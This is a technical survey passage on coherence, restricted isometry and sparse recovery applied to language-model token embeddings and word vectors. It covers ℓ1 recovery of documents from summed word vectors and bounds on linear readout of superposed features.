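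Jia and colleagues sampled 4,096 random tokens from each of eight models, including ordinary language models and diffusion models, which generate text by removing noise. For each token, they recorded the largest cosine between its input embedding and those of all other eligible tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, their means and standard deviations reproduce Guha's ε almost exactly, so the two studies' results match for the bulk of the distribution. The table compares Llama 3.1 8B with random vectors of the same size.

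| Input embeddings, d = 4,096, n about 128,000 | Llama 3.1 8B | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | 0.016 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| Mean plus two standard deviations | 0.055 | 0.031 |
| Nearest neighbour's cosine, median token | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Nearest neighbour's cosine, 99th percentile | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Largest cosine | above 0.7 | about 0.10 |

The first three rows differ modestly, and the shared mean accounts for two thirds of the gap in the third row. The lower rows differ by factors of four to eight. In this model, 99.9 per cent of token pairs have an absolute cosine of at most 0.1, but the median token has a neighbour with an absolute cosine of 0.32.

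Jia and colleagues, Guha, Luisto, and Liu and colleagues don't give the overall maximum for any model, and there appears to be no published value of μ for a large language model's token matrix. But the sampled neighbours include pairs with cosines above 0.5 in all eight models, so μ is also above 0.5, and a coherence guarantee for k = 2 requires it to be below 1/3. The Babel condition also fails at k = 2, so neither condition guarantees recovery of more than one active token.

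In two of the models, 1% of sampled tokens have a neighbour with a cosine similarity above about 0.75 (LLaDA2.0-mini) or 0.81 (Moonlight 16B). When their columns are scaled to unit length, these matrices fail the condition δ_2k < 1/√2 for every k ≥ 1. This does not show that ℓ1 minimisation fails on them.

A single token survives a great deal of random noise in spite of its close neighbours. Jia and colleagues added Gaussian noise to token embeddings from an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion, and checked whether the original token still had the highest cosine with the result. It did so half the time even when the noise was 14 times as long as the embedding. The reason is that in 4,096 dimensions very little of the noise lies along any one direction. The probability that a particular token at cosine a overtakes the original is

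P(Z > √(d(1 − a)/2)/κ),

where Z is a standard normal variable and κ is the length of the noise divided by the length of the embedding. With κ = 5, a neighbour at cosine 0.9 overtakes about once in 500 draws, and an orthogonal token practically never. The measured half-way point, 14.2, is close to the 14.4 that Jia and colleagues calculate for perfectly orthogonal tokens. However, this tests random noise and one active token. Interference from other active tokens isn't random, and may point straight at a neighbour.

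### Squared overlaps and the width of the model

Liu and colleagues study how overlaps affect a model's loss. In their toy model, the input x has n features. Feature i is active with probability pᵢ, and when active its value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. The model compresses x to d numbers, h = Wᵀx, and reconstructs it as ReLU(Wh + b), where b is a learned bias. Row i of W is both the direction that represents feature i and the vector used to read it out. Training minimises the squared error.

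Weight decay controls superposition in the experiments. Ordinary decay shrinks the less important rows to zero, leaving roughly d features that barely interfere. A reversed version pulls every row towards length 1, so all the features remain and must overlap. The loss under ordinary decay depends on how often the dropped features occur, while under the reversed version it falls approximately as 1/d for a wide range of feature frequencies. With 10,240 features and d between 8 and 1,024, the fitted exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three different frequency distributions.

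Geometry explains the second result. If feature j alone is active, it adds an error of about the squared inner product of rows i and j to feature i, and typical squared overlaps shrink as 1/d. Among the rows longer than 1, which belong to the more frequent features, the mean squared overlap matched the square of the Welch bound. Their absolute overlaps also varied much less than those of random vectors in most runs. Unlike in the language models above, training in this toy model packs the important directions better than chance, because every overlap adds directly to the loss.

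The rows for less frequent features are shorter and overlap more, because only about d²/2 rows can belong to the well-spread group. Liu and colleagues report that the mean squared overlap among these shorter rows was sometimes around 1 and hardly fell as d grew. When the overlap is that high, μ is near 1 and the matrix has no coherence guarantee beyond k = 1, even if its loss follows the 1/d law.

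To connect this with real models, Liu and colleagues treat tokens as the features and the unembedding matrix as W. They studied models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. After scaling each row to length 1, without subtracting the mean, they computed the mean squared cosine over all pairs of rows and found that it roughly follows 1/d. They describe these data as quite noisy and did not fit a line to them. The exponent they report for language models, 0.91 ± 0.04, comes instead from fitting how the models' loss on four text collections falls with d, with a separate constant for each combination of family and collection.

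Luisto's figures suggest that the shared mean accounts for some of the noise. The mean squared cosine, which is the square of the mean plus the variance, is 0.076 (58/d) for GPT-2 small and 0.098 (100/d) for GPT-2 medium. GPT-2 uses one matrix for input and output, so these are also the overlaps in its unembedding. The mean squared cosine rises with width, but the variance alone is 2.2/d in the small model and 2.3/d in the medium one, as the geometric argument predicts. The variance, or a properly centred version of it, is also the better quantity to compare with the loss, because adding the same vector to every output row leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

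A mean squared overlap near 1/d means that the columns spread over most of the available dimensions and have no strong common direction. It can't show that they are arranged better than random vectors, whose mean squared overlap is exactly 1/d. The smallest possible value, the square of the Welch bound, is only slightly lower when n is much larger than d. For 32,000 columns in 4,096 dimensions, the mean squared overlap is 0.000244 for random vectors and 0.000213 at the minimum. Yet coherence guarantees only k = 5 for random columns, compared with k = 34 at the Welch bound.

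The mean squared cosine also doesn't put a useful limit on the number of pairs with high overlap. If the mean is 1/4,096, up to 4/4,096 of the pairs can have an absolute cosine of 0.5 or more, which is 500,000 out of 512 million pairs.

### What a measurement should include

A study should first report the mutual coherence μ and the pair of tokens that produces it, because the implications for a decoder would be very different if the pair were two spellings of one word, two under-trained tokens or two unrelated common words. It should also state how it handles special and unused tokens, since Jia and colleagues exclude special tokens and a single duplicate row can determine μ.

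Quantiles of nearest-neighbour cosine across tokens show whether the maximum is an outlier and indicate how much of the vocabulary would have to be removed for coherence to give a useful guarantee. In Qwen 3 8B, slightly more than a tenth of the sampled tokens have a neighbour with cosine above 1/3, so removing at most about that share of the vocabulary would extend the guarantee to k = 2. The guarantee for k = 3 requires μ below 0.2, but more than half the tokens have a neighbour above that. In Llama 3.1 8B, between a tenth and a half of the tokens have a neighbour above 1/3.

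The Babel function should accompany these figures for every number of columns up to the sparsity of interest, because it shows whether a column with one close neighbour has many more. In Moonlight 16B, a token has on average 12 neighbours with cosines above 0.3, so its large overlaps cannot be treated as isolated pairs. In Qwen 3 8B, a token has on average 0.4 such neighbours.

These statistics depend on whether the matrix is raw, centred or whitened. Reports on an unembedding matrix should give the centred values first, because the raw matrix contains a mean that doesn't affect the model's predictions. When a decoder must separate a matrix's columns from a sum, the raw version matters if there is noise, and a whitened version shows how much of the overlap comes only from stretching. Papers that report whitened values should also state any rescaling of the columns after whitening.

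Each overlap statistic should be reported with its value for random vectors with the same n and d. This baseline takes only a few lines of code, and without it a reader can't tell whether an ε of 0.06 reflects training or only the dimension.

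## Recovery of real texts from word vectors that fail both conditions

A decoder can work on real text even when the matrix fails the coherence and restricted isometry conditions. In the most direct test of this on learned vectors, Arora, Khodak and colleagues added up the vectors of the words in real documents and tried to recover the words from the sum (*A Compressed Sensing View of Unsupervised Text Embeddings, Bag-of-n-Grams, and LSTMs*, 2018). They used a kind of word vector that predates transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Khodak's master's thesis, *On the Compressed Sensing Properties of Word Embeddings* (2018), presents the same experiments and gives more detail on how to check the geometry behind them.

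Methods such as word2vec and GloVe give each word one fixed vector, learned from which words occur near one another in a large body of text. Words that often appear together get vectors with high inner products, and so do synonyms. Arora and colleagues conclude from this training objective that the vectors can't have low coherence or the RIP. They don't report μ or δ_k for their matrices, but one pair of close synonyms could make the coherence high and violate the RIP for any k above 1.

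### Sums of words from film reviews

As before, x holds a document's word counts and k is the number of distinct words in it. The documents came from two collections of film reviews, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and IMDB. IMDB reviews are on average more than ten times longer than those in SST.

Arora and colleagues took 200 documents from each collection, computed y using vectors of 50 to 1,600 dimensions, and estimated x by ℓ1 minimisation. They scored each estimate by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of returned words that were in the document and the share of the document's words that the solver returned. F1 is 1 only if the solver returns exactly the document's words.

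Most of the tests used Squared Norm (SN) vectors, which were trained on Amazon product reviews with a method similar to GloVe. The baseline was a matrix of Rademacher vectors, whose entries are 1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability. The documents do not depend on the random draw, so guarantees for one fixed vector apply to the baseline. Its columns are statistically interchangeable, so the probability of recovering a document exactly depends on how many distinct words it contains, not which words they are. Any effect of word choice on recovery with the trained vectors must therefore come from training.

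The trained vectors needed about half as many dimensions as the random ones for near-perfect recovery. Arora and colleagues then fixed d at 200 and compared 1,000 real documents with sets of words picked at random. The trained vectors did better than random vectors on the real documents and worse on the random sets.

With a random matrix, recovery can't depend on the support in this way. *How little data is enough?* summarises what David Donoho and Jared Tanner proved for large Gaussian matrices. For a given d and n, ℓ1 minimisation recovers almost all k-sparse vectors when k is below a threshold and almost none when k is above it. With trained vectors, recovery can be much more likely to succeed on one support than on another of the same size.

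Success on real documents doesn't contradict any theorem, since both conditions are only sufficient. Recovery was poor on random word sets, which shows that ℓ1 minimisation with these vectors actually fails on many supports. The same matrix still beat the random baseline on real documents. A matrix can therefore fail a uniform condition, or even uniform recovery itself, without failing on the inputs that occur in practice.

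The halving of d is a narrow result, obtained with SN vectors trained on reviews, which are close in subject to the test documents. At d = 300, Arora and colleagues also tried GloVe and word2vec vectors and other training texts, including Wikipedia and Google News. After scaling to unit length, the widely used vectors beat random ones on IMDB but only matched them on SST. SN vectors did best and were the only ones that worked well without scaling. The advantage over random vectors also disappeared when Arora and colleagues encoded groups of neighbouring words using products of the trained vectors.

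The comparison with random word sets may also be affected by word frequency. If the random sets were drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, they consisted mostly of rare words, whereas real documents contain many common ones. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to the words in a document belonging together, but word frequency could explain part of it. Shuffling words between real documents would separate the two effects, because it keeps the word frequencies but breaks up words that belong together.

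A similar gap between theory and practice appears in text classification. Arora and colleagues prove that, with enough random dimensions, a linear classifier trained on sums of word vectors does nearly as well as the best one trained on word counts. The proof needs the RIP because such a classifier is a weighted sum of its training documents, so its predictions depend only on inner products between documents, which the RIP approximately preserves. The theorem does not cover trained vectors, yet 1,600-dimensional sums of GloVe vectors classified 89.2 per cent of IMDB reviews correctly, against 88.3 per cent for word counts. This is weaker evidence than the recovery test because, as Khodak notes, trained vectors also contain information from their training text that helps a classifier generalise.

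### The exact condition for one set of words

Word counts are never negative, so a solver can use nonnegative ℓ1 minimisation, which picks the vector with the smallest sum among the nonnegative vectors that fit y. Whether it succeeds depends on the support T, the set of distinct words in the document, and not on how often each word occurs.

The ordinary null space property limits how much of any null vector can sit on k entries. The nonnegative null space property for T restricts fewer vectors:

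if Ah = 0, h is not zero, and no entry of h outside T is negative, then the entries of h sum to more than zero.

This property is necessary and sufficient for recovery on T. To see that it is sufficient, suppose x is the true vector and x′ is another nonnegative solution. Their difference h = x′ − x is in the null space and equals x′ outside T, so it is nonnegative there. The property then makes the sum of x′ larger than the sum of x, so the solver returns x. For the converse, suppose some h violates the property. Adding a small positive multiple of h to x keeps every entry nonnegative, because the entries of x on T are strictly positive. The new vector still fits y and its sum is no larger than that of x, so x isn't the unique answer.

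There is an equivalent condition that is easier to picture and to check. Look for a vector g with

⟨g, aᵢ⟩ = 1 for every i in T, and ⟨g, aⱼ⟩ < 1 for every other j.

The points v with ⟨g, v⟩ = 1 form a hyperplane. It contains the vectors of all the document's words, and every other word vector lies on the same side of it as the origin. Arora and colleagues call this the supporting hyperplane property for T. Their definition also requires the columns to be in general position, which rules out dependencies among small sets of them.

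Such a g guarantees that the true x is the only nonnegative solution with the smallest sum. For any nonnegative solution x′, ⟨g, y⟩ equals the sum of the entries of x′, each multiplied by the corresponding ⟨g, aⱼ⟩. These multipliers are 1 for words in T and less than 1 for all other words, so the entries of x′ sum to at least ⟨g, y⟩, and to strictly more if x′ uses any word outside T. The true x uses only words in T, so its entries sum to exactly ⟨g, y⟩. Because the columns in T are linearly independent, no other solution uses only those words.

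Donoho and Tanner published the geometric version as a theorem in 2005. It concerns the polytope that is the smallest convex set containing all the columns and the origin. Nonnegative ℓ1 minimisation recovers every nonnegative vector with support T if and only if the columns in T are the vertices of a face of this polytope. The hyperplane defined by g touches the polytope along that face.

Yellow, the sum of red and green in the three-colour example, satisfies the condition. With g = (1, √3), the inner products with red and green are both 1, and the inner product with blue is −2. The line between red and green is an edge of the triangle, so a solver that rules out negative amounts recovers yellow correctly. White contains all three colours, and no line passes through all three corners of a triangle, so the condition fails for white.

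Yellow also separates the two solvers. Ordinary ℓ1 minimisation has a matching condition, which Mousavi, Rezaee and Ayanzadeh (2019), in *A Survey on Compressive Sensing*, describe under the name of the range space property. For a vector with positive entries on T, it requires every outside inner product to lie between −1 and 1. Blue's is −2, which is why ordinary ℓ1 minimisation returned minus blue. Success of the ordinary solver on a document therefore implies the supporting hyperplane property, but the reverse doesn't hold. (Arora and colleagues state the implication the wrong way round in one sentence, although their theorem has it right.)

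Multiplying A on the left by an invertible matrix doesn't affect the supporting hyperplane property, because one can adjust g to compensate. The null space property has the same advantage over μ and δ_k, which can change under such a multiplication.

### Checking a document

For a single document, the check takes time polynomial in d and n. Khodak writes it as a linear program with d + 1 unknowns, the d entries of a vector h and an offset b. The program requires ⟨h, aᵢ⟩ = b for each word in the document, ⟨h, aⱼ⟩ ≤ b − 1 for every other word, and 0 ≤ b − 1 for the origin. The gap of 1 is arbitrary, because multiplying h and b by a positive constant scales the gap. If a solution exists, dividing h by b gives g.

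Khodak found such programs hard to solve in practice and replaced them with a smooth problem, which keeps the equations for the document's words and minimises the sum of cubed violations over all other words and the origin. The minimum is zero exactly when the hyperplane exists.

Arora and colleagues ran this check and several decoders on 500 randomly chosen documents from each collection. The trained vectors satisfied the supporting hyperplane property more often than random vectors did. Arora and colleagues plot these rates against dimension but don't tabulate them, so the comparison is more useful than any single rate.

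Orthogonal matching pursuit was less reliable. Khodak reports that it sometimes works poorly with trained vectors and suggests that this is because it depends on low coherence. This could happen when a document contains two words with orthogonal vectors and an absent word has cosine 0.7 with each. The inner products with the sum are then 1 for each word in the document and 1.4 for the absent one, so the algorithm picks the absent word first and wastes one of its k steps. ℓ1 minimisation can still succeed, since g doesn't have to point along the sum.

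A modified version, which removes words with negative coefficients and recomputes the chosen set at each step, recovered documents from SN vectors almost as often as ℓ1 minimisation did, but it did badly with GloVe vectors. The two training methods are similar, so seemingly minor details of training can affect whether a particular decoder recovers the text.

### Why related words may be easier to recover

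Arora and colleagues propose that real texts can be recovered because words from the same document have similar vectors, which makes it easier to separate them from the rest of the vocabulary with a hyperplane. This separation might fail for random sets of words.

Suppose a vocabulary has 20,000 words in 20 topics of 1,000 words each, and the word vectors have dimension d = 200. Words in the same topic have cosines of about 0.3, and words in different topics have cosines as small as those of random vectors. For a document of 20 distinct words, g is the shortest vector that has inner product 1 with each of their word vectors. The difficulty of the document is roughly the number of absent words whose vectors have inner product 1 or more with g.

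| Vectors and document | Absent words on the wrong side |
|---|---|
| Random vectors, any 20 words | about 26 |
| Topic vectors, 20 words from one topic | about 1 |
| Topic vectors, one word from each topic | about 240 |

When all 20 words share a topic, g can be much shorter, because the shared direction contributes to all 20 inner products. A shorter g has smaller inner products with unrelated words, and practically none of them reach 1. The other 980 words of the topic can still reach 1, each with the same probability as a word in the random case. When the 20 words come from different topics, every absent word shares a topic with one of them, so its inner product with g is centered at about 0.3 instead of zero, and many more words reach 1.

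These numbers measure difficulty and don't predict failure, since a longer g may correct the violations. But they match the pattern in the experiments, where trained vectors did better than random ones on real documents and worse on random word sets. They also show that closeness leaves related but absent words as hard to exclude as before, so the gain depends on how much of the vocabulary is off topic.

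Arora and colleagues tried to explain the recovery with a model in which a document has a context vector c, and each word w appears with probability proportional to exp⟨c, v_w⟩, where v_w is the word's vector. Under this model, the best estimate of the context vector is roughly the sum of the document's word vectors, and the document's words should be the ones closest to that sum. In real documents, however, some absent words were often closer to the sum than words in the document were. ℓ1 minimisation also recovered some words whose inner product with the sum was negative, which a cluster of similar words can't explain. Arora and colleagues leave a rigorous explanation to later work, and Khodak's thesis leaves the question open.

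### Statistical restricted isometry

A version of the RIP that allows some bad supports might instead explain the recovery. A matrix has the statistical RIP if, for k columns drawn uniformly at random, all eigenvalues of their Gram matrix lie within δ of 1 with probability at least 1 − ε. This condition is far easier to satisfy than the uniform RIP. A single pair of nearly parallel columns hardly affects it, because very few random supports contain both.

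Barg, Mazumdar and Wang (2015), in *Restricted isometry property of random subdictionaries*, give conditions for the statistical RIP that anyone can compute from the matrix. Besides μ, they use the mean square coherence μ̄². To find it, average each column's squared cosines with all the other columns, then take the largest of these averages. Up to constants, and for a failure probability that doesn't shrink with k, the main requirements are that

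μ is at most of order (k log k)^(−1/4) and μ̄² is at most of order 1/k.

There is also a limit on the largest singular value of A. The ordinary coherence guarantee requires μ to be below about 1/(2k), so the new requirement on the worst pair is much weaker, and the new guarantee depends mostly on the average.

One example comes from a family of binary codes. At d = 4,096 it gives 2⁴⁶ columns with μ = 1/16 and μ̄² below 1/d. Coherence guarantees recovery only up to k = 8 for this matrix. As the matrices in the family grow, coherence guarantees recovery up to k of order d^(1/3), whereas the statistical RIP holds as long as k log k is at most of order d. However, the theorem's constants are so restrictive that, with d = 4,096 and n = 32,000, it covers supports of at most four columns for any matrix. At practical sizes, sampling random supports and computing the eigenvalues of their Gram matrices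 is a better way to test the statistical RIP.

The statistical RIP concerns only the columns inside the support, so it doesn't guarantee recovery by itself. An earlier version of the work, *Random Subdictionaries and Coherence Conditions for Sparse Signal Recovery* (Barg, Mazumdar and Wang, 2013), also requires that, for most supports, no column outside the support has a large sum of squared cosines with the columns inside. Under both conditions, ℓ1 minimisation recovers a sparse vector with high probability, provided that its support is uniformly random and its signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative.

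Real texts violate both provisos. Word counts are all positive, so overlaps in the same direction add up, whereas random signs would let them cancel. The supports of real documents are also a tiny fraction of all possible supports. A vocabulary of 20,000 words has about 4 × 10⁶⁷ sets of 20 words. If one set in a million is bad, there are about 4 × 10⁶¹ bad sets, more than enough to include every text ever written.

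Arora and colleagues reject the statistical RIP as an explanation because training gives words that appear together high inner products. A real document is therefore more likely than a random set of words to be a support on which near-isometry fails. In the invented example, the 20 words from one topic have a Gram matrix with an eigenvalue of about 6.7, far from 1, while the 20 words from different topics behave much like random vectors. Judged by near-isometry, the one-topic document should be harder to recover, but it is easier. The measured results also count against the statistical RIP, since a theorem about random supports would at best have predicted success on the random word sets, where trained vectors did worse than the baseline.

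### Whether this carries over to transformers

A search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no repetition of these experiments on transformer embeddings, though one may exist elsewhere. The closest match was *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025), which uses a sparse decoder on token vectors from the language model Qwen 2.5 for another purpose. It approximates the vector of one token by a weighted sum of eight others. For example, the Portuguese word "várias" becomes a mixture of "varias", "varios", "diversas" and five more tokens, one with a negative weight. This isn't a recovery test, because there was no original sparse vector to compare with the result.

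The 2018 findings might not hold for transformer embeddings. The closest pairs of these embeddings are often spelling variants, and a text may contain only one of them. An absent near-duplicate is the hardest kind of word to exclude, and its closeness to the rest of the document doesn't make this easier. However, transformer embeddings have many more dimensions. By Ayaz and Rauhut's estimate for a single fixed vector, random columns with d = 4,096 and n = 32,000 would recover a text of about 125 distinct tokens with 99 per cent probability. A useful repetition would need longer texts or a projection to fewer dimensions, since otherwise transformer embeddings and random vectors might both recover every text.

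A test of a language model's token vectors could reuse most of the original design. For each text, the test would check the supporting hyperplane property with the model's token vectors and with random vectors of the same size, then repeat both checks on shuffled texts with the same word frequencies. The result would describe the embedding matrix and not what the network stores, because attention multiplies the token vectors by other learned matrices before adding them up.

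The choice of decoder limits what such a test can show about the network. ℓ1 minimisation solves a new optimisation problem for every document, and the vector g that certifies success differs for each set of words. A linear readout must use the same probe vectors for every input, so fixed-support guarantees for it need separate proofs.

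## Coherence conditions when features are read by inner products

A neural network layer begins by taking inner products of its input with fixed weight vectors, as does a linear probe, which researchers train to detect one feature from the activations. Neither runs ℓ1 minimisation. With this simpler decoder, the overlaps between feature vectors are themselves the errors, so coherence gives more than a sufficient condition for recovery.

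### Readout with A's own columns

Suppose the columns have length 1 and the coefficients lie between −1 and 1. The simplest readout uses each feature's own column as its probe. Since y is the sum of the active columns weighted by their coefficients,

⟨aᵢ, y⟩ = xᵢ + Σ xⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩, with the sum over the other active features.

The interference is a sum of at most k terms, each at most μ in absolute value, so the error is at most kμ. If feature i is active, at most k − 1 other features can interfere, so the error is at most (k − 1)μ.

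The exact worst case is the cumulative coherence μ₁(k). To reach it, take the column whose k largest overlaps have the greatest total, and set those k features to 1 or −1 so that all the terms have the same sign. For k = 1 the worst error is μ itself. If two columns have cosine 0.9 and only one of the features is present, the readout for the other is 0.9. ℓ1 minimisation could still recover such a vector, but this readout can't. (If coefficients are never negative, only overlaps of the same sign add up.)

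Often one only needs to know which features are present. If every active coefficient is 1, the inequalities from the matching pursuit proof show that a threshold on the inner products separates active features from absent ones whenever k < (1 + 1/μ)/2. Unequal coefficients make this harder, because a threshold must classify every feature at once. If the weakest active coefficient is 0.2 instead of 1, μ must be five times smaller to guarantee this separation. The condition for matching pursuit doesn't change, because it needs only one correct column at each step.

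### Separate probe vectors

The probe for feature i can be any vector bᵢ, scaled so that ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ = 1. The same calculation then bounds the error by k times the cross-coherence, the largest |⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩| over all pairs i ≠ j. Without a fixed scale, shrinking the probes would reduce every product, including the wanted ones ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) shrink the probes for three vectors at 120 degrees by factors of 10 and 20. The largest unwanted product falls to 0.05, but rescaling the probes brings it back to 0.5.

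Research on learned solvers for sparse coding already used this quantity. *Ada-LISTA* (2020) defines it as the mutual coherence between two matrices, and *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds* (2018) defines the "generalized mutual coherence" of A as the smallest value any probes achieve. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) shows that finding this minimum is a linear program. The program splits into one small program per feature, each with d + 1 unknowns.

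The minimum, η, also gives a condition for ℓ1 recovery. The earlier linear-programming test guarantees recovery when kα < 1/2, where α is the worst error of the best linear probes on a single feature. Since α = η/(1 + η), this is equivalent to k < (1 + 1/η)/2, which is the coherence condition with η in place of μ. η is never larger than μ because A's own columns are among the permitted probes.

Separate probes can undo stretching. Squashing the colour vectors to a tenth of their height raised μ from 0.5 to 0.985, but the cross-coherence stays at 0.5 if the probes are stretched tenfold in the same direction. However, the probe for green is then (−0.5, 8.66), which has a length of about 8.7 and can amplify noise in the activations by that factor.

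The probes can't reduce interference below the Welch bound, however. Borobia and colleagues prove this by bounding the sum of squared entries in the n × n matrix of products ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩, which, like the Gram matrix, has rank at most d and ones on its diagonal. They also give a formula for the probes with the smallest mean squared interference, which are the rows of the pseudoinverse of A, each rescaled so that its inner product with its own feature is 1. These probes may still leave one large overlap, which the linear program would reduce.

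For any k, a linear program also gives the smallest worst-case error that a probe for feature i can achieve, because the worst-case error is a maximum of linear functions of the probe. One can therefore decide in polynomial time whether a given matrix allows uniform linear readout. This is much easier than certifying the restricted isometry property, although a matrix with 32,000 columns would require 32,000 such programs.

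### The dimensions needed for every support

Garg and colleagues divide the claim that language models store features linearly into two parts. Linear representation means the activation vector is Ax, where x holds the feature values, and linear accessibility means fixed linear probes can recover x from Ax. They ask how large the activation dimension d must be for some A and some set of probes to recover every k-sparse x with entries between −1 and 1 to within an error of ε.

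A d of order k² log n is enough. Their proof uses random columns with entries 1/√d or −1/√d as their own probes. The chance that a given pair overlaps by more than μ is at most 2exp(−dμ²/2). Setting μ = ε/k and adding up over all pairs gives a success probability of at least 1 − δ when

d = (2k²/ε²)(2 ln n + ln(1/δ)).

Garg and colleagues conclude that a layer can store exponentially many features, but the exponent is proportional to d/k², so the guaranteed number falls quickly as k grows. With d = 4,096 and ε = 0.5, it is 8.9 million at k = 4, 28,000 at k = 5, and only 13 at k = 10. Orthogonal directions would allow 4,096.

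They also prove that d must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(n/k), whatever the columns and probes. ℓ1 minimisation needs only order k log(n/k). A proof that many vectors in few dimensions must overlap wouldn't be enough, because the probes can differ from the columns. The argument therefore concerns the table of products ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩:

1. The table has rank at most d. Its diagonal entries are within ε of 1, because each probe must read its own feature correctly.
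2. Call an off-diagonal entry large if its absolute value exceeds ε/k. No row can have 2k large entries. If one did, at least k of them would have the same sign, by the pigeonhole principle. Setting those k features to 1 and the rest to 0 would then push the readout of an absent feature beyond ε.
3. A theorem of Alon gives a lower bound on the rank of a table with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere. If the table has r rows and its other entries are below η in absolute value, the rank is at least a constant times log r/(η² log(1/η)). If d is smaller than this with η of about ε/k, the table must contain a large entry. Applied to the whole table, the theorem guarantees only one.
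4. So the proof applies it to every group of r = n/(4k + 1) features, keeping only their rows and columns. These smaller tables also have rank at most d, so every group of r features contains a pair with a large entry.
5. Now draw a graph with an edge between two features whenever either one's probe responds strongly to the other. Every group of r features contains an edge, and by Turán's theorem the graph must then have at least n²/(2r) − n/2 edges. That is 2k per feature. Each edge accounts for at least one large entry, so some row has at least 2k of them, which step 2 ruled out.

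The factor k² comes from step 3, where the permitted overlap ε/k appears squared.

The theorem gives no value for its constant, and it requires ε to exceed √5 × k^(3/2)/√n. For n = 32,000 and ε = 0.5, it covers only k up to 11. A simpler argument gives usable numbers, without the logarithmic factors. The sum of squares that Borobia and colleagues use implies that, if k is at most √(n − 1), some probe has k unwanted responses totalling at least k times the Welch bound. For n = 32,000, k = 20 and ε = 0.5, no choice of columns and probes can succeed with fewer than about 1,450 dimensions.

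### Correlated columns that can still be read

Garg and colleagues show how separate probes can read columns that are nearly parallel. Take n + 2 nearly orthogonal unit vectors, c₁, …, cₙ, a* and b*, and set

aᵢ = cᵢ + λa* and bᵢ = cᵢ + λb*.

With λ = 3, any two columns have a cosine of about 0.9, and so do any two probes, while a feature's own column and probe have a cosine of only about 0.1. Yet the response ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ is close to ⟨cᵢ, cⱼ⟩, because a* and b* are nearly orthogonal to each other and to all the cᵢ. If they are exactly orthogonal, the responses are identical to those of the original vectors, and the construction needs only two extra dimensions.

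High coherence of A therefore rules out readout with A's own columns, but ruling out linear readout in general requires showing that every choice of probes fails. Many token matrices have a shared direction much like λa*, and a probe orthogonal to that direction is unaffected by it. The construction is also relevant to sparse autoencoders, whose encoder and decoder contain different vectors for the same feature. Garg and colleagues point out that neither vector has to be the feature's one "true" direction, since one can be the probe and the other the representation.

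Features whose columns are not orthogonal can still be read without interference if the probes or columns are long enough. For two unit columns with cosine 0.9, a probe that has inner product 1 with one column and 0 with the other needs a length of at least 2.3. At cosine 0.99, it needs a length of at least 7.1. If the columns are identical, no probe can separate them. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that if all columns and probes have length at most 1, then as the error tends to zero, the columns of different features must become orthogonal and each probe must align with its own feature's column.

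*Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) shows that small errors in a network's implicit probes do the most damage when the active features' columns are highly correlated. In the construction with λ = 3, the sum of 20 active columns, each with coefficient 1, has a length of about 60, compared with about 4.5 without the shared direction. A probe error pointing along the sum therefore changes the probe's reading by about 13 times as much.

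### Adding a bias and an activation function

A network layer usually adds a bias to each inner product and applies a function such as ReLU. Garg and colleagues show that this doesn't change how the required dimension grows. They consider features that are either 0 or 1 and require only that each probe's response exceed some threshold exactly when its feature is present. For k below √n, d must again be at least of order (k²/log k) log(n/k). A bias shifts the threshold, and an increasing activation function preserves the order of the responses, so neither can separate inputs that a threshold can't.

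The proof again finds 2k large entries in one row, now above 1/k. If k of them are positive, those features together push an absent feature over its threshold. (The printed proof deals only with this case. If they are negative, a cut-off of 1/(k − 1) lets k − 1 of them cancel a feature that is present, and the rate stays the same.)

The result is about rates and worst cases, so a ReLU can still help a great deal in particular settings. Shi and colleagues give the example of two sparse features stored in one dimension. As the features become rarer, the share of their variance that a ReLU decoder leaves unexplained approaches zero, while every linear decoder leaves at least half unexplained.

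For a given matrix and features that are 0 or 1, Borobia and colleagues show how to find the exact sparsity up to which a threshold can detect feature i. The calculation writes aᵢ as a weighted sum of the other columns, with weights between −1 and 1. It then minimises the larger of two totals:

- the sum of the positive weights;
- 1 plus the sum of the absolute values of the negative weights.

Detection works for every combination of at most s active features exactly when the minimum exceeds s. In the colour example, red is minus green minus blue, and no other weights give red, so the minimum is 3. A threshold should therefore detect red when at most two colours are active, but not when all three are. The inner product with red is at least 0.5 when red is present with at most one other colour, and at most 0 when red is absent. All three colours together give the zero vector, so they can't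 be distinguished from no colour at all.

These requirements cover every feature and every support, but a layer may work under much weaker ones. As Garg and colleagues note, a next layer of d₂ neurons has only d₂ probes, so it can't read out all n features separately.

### A guarantee for one support

*High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) proves a guarantee for linear readout with a fixed set of k active features. The columns are independent random unit vectors in d dimensions that serve as their own probes, and the coefficients are at most 1 in absolute value and don't depend on the columns. The inner product of two columns is equally likely to be positive or negative and has a typical size of 1/√d. The k inner products partly cancel, so their sum is typically around √(k/d) instead of k/√d.

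More precisely, the probability that the interference on one feature reaches ε is at most 2exp(−dε²/(2k)). Adding this up over n features gives a total failure probability of at most δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ).

This bound assumes no noise. With noise, part of the tolerance ε has to cover the noise, which raises the required dimension. The bound grows with k, while the uniform bound grows with k².

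When n = 32,000, k = 20, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the factor 2k/ε² is 160 and ln(6,400,000) is 15.67, so about 2,500 dimensions are enough. The uniform route requires μ below ε/k = 0.025. For random columns, the formula of Garg and colleagues gives about 66,000 dimensions without the δ term and 81,000 with it.

| Guarantee (n = 32,000, k = 20, ε = 0.5) | Columns | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed support, δ = 0.01 | Random | about 2,500 |
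| Every support, from μ < ε/k | Random | about 66,000 |
| Every support, from sums of 20 overlaps, δ = 0.01 | Random | about 31,000 |
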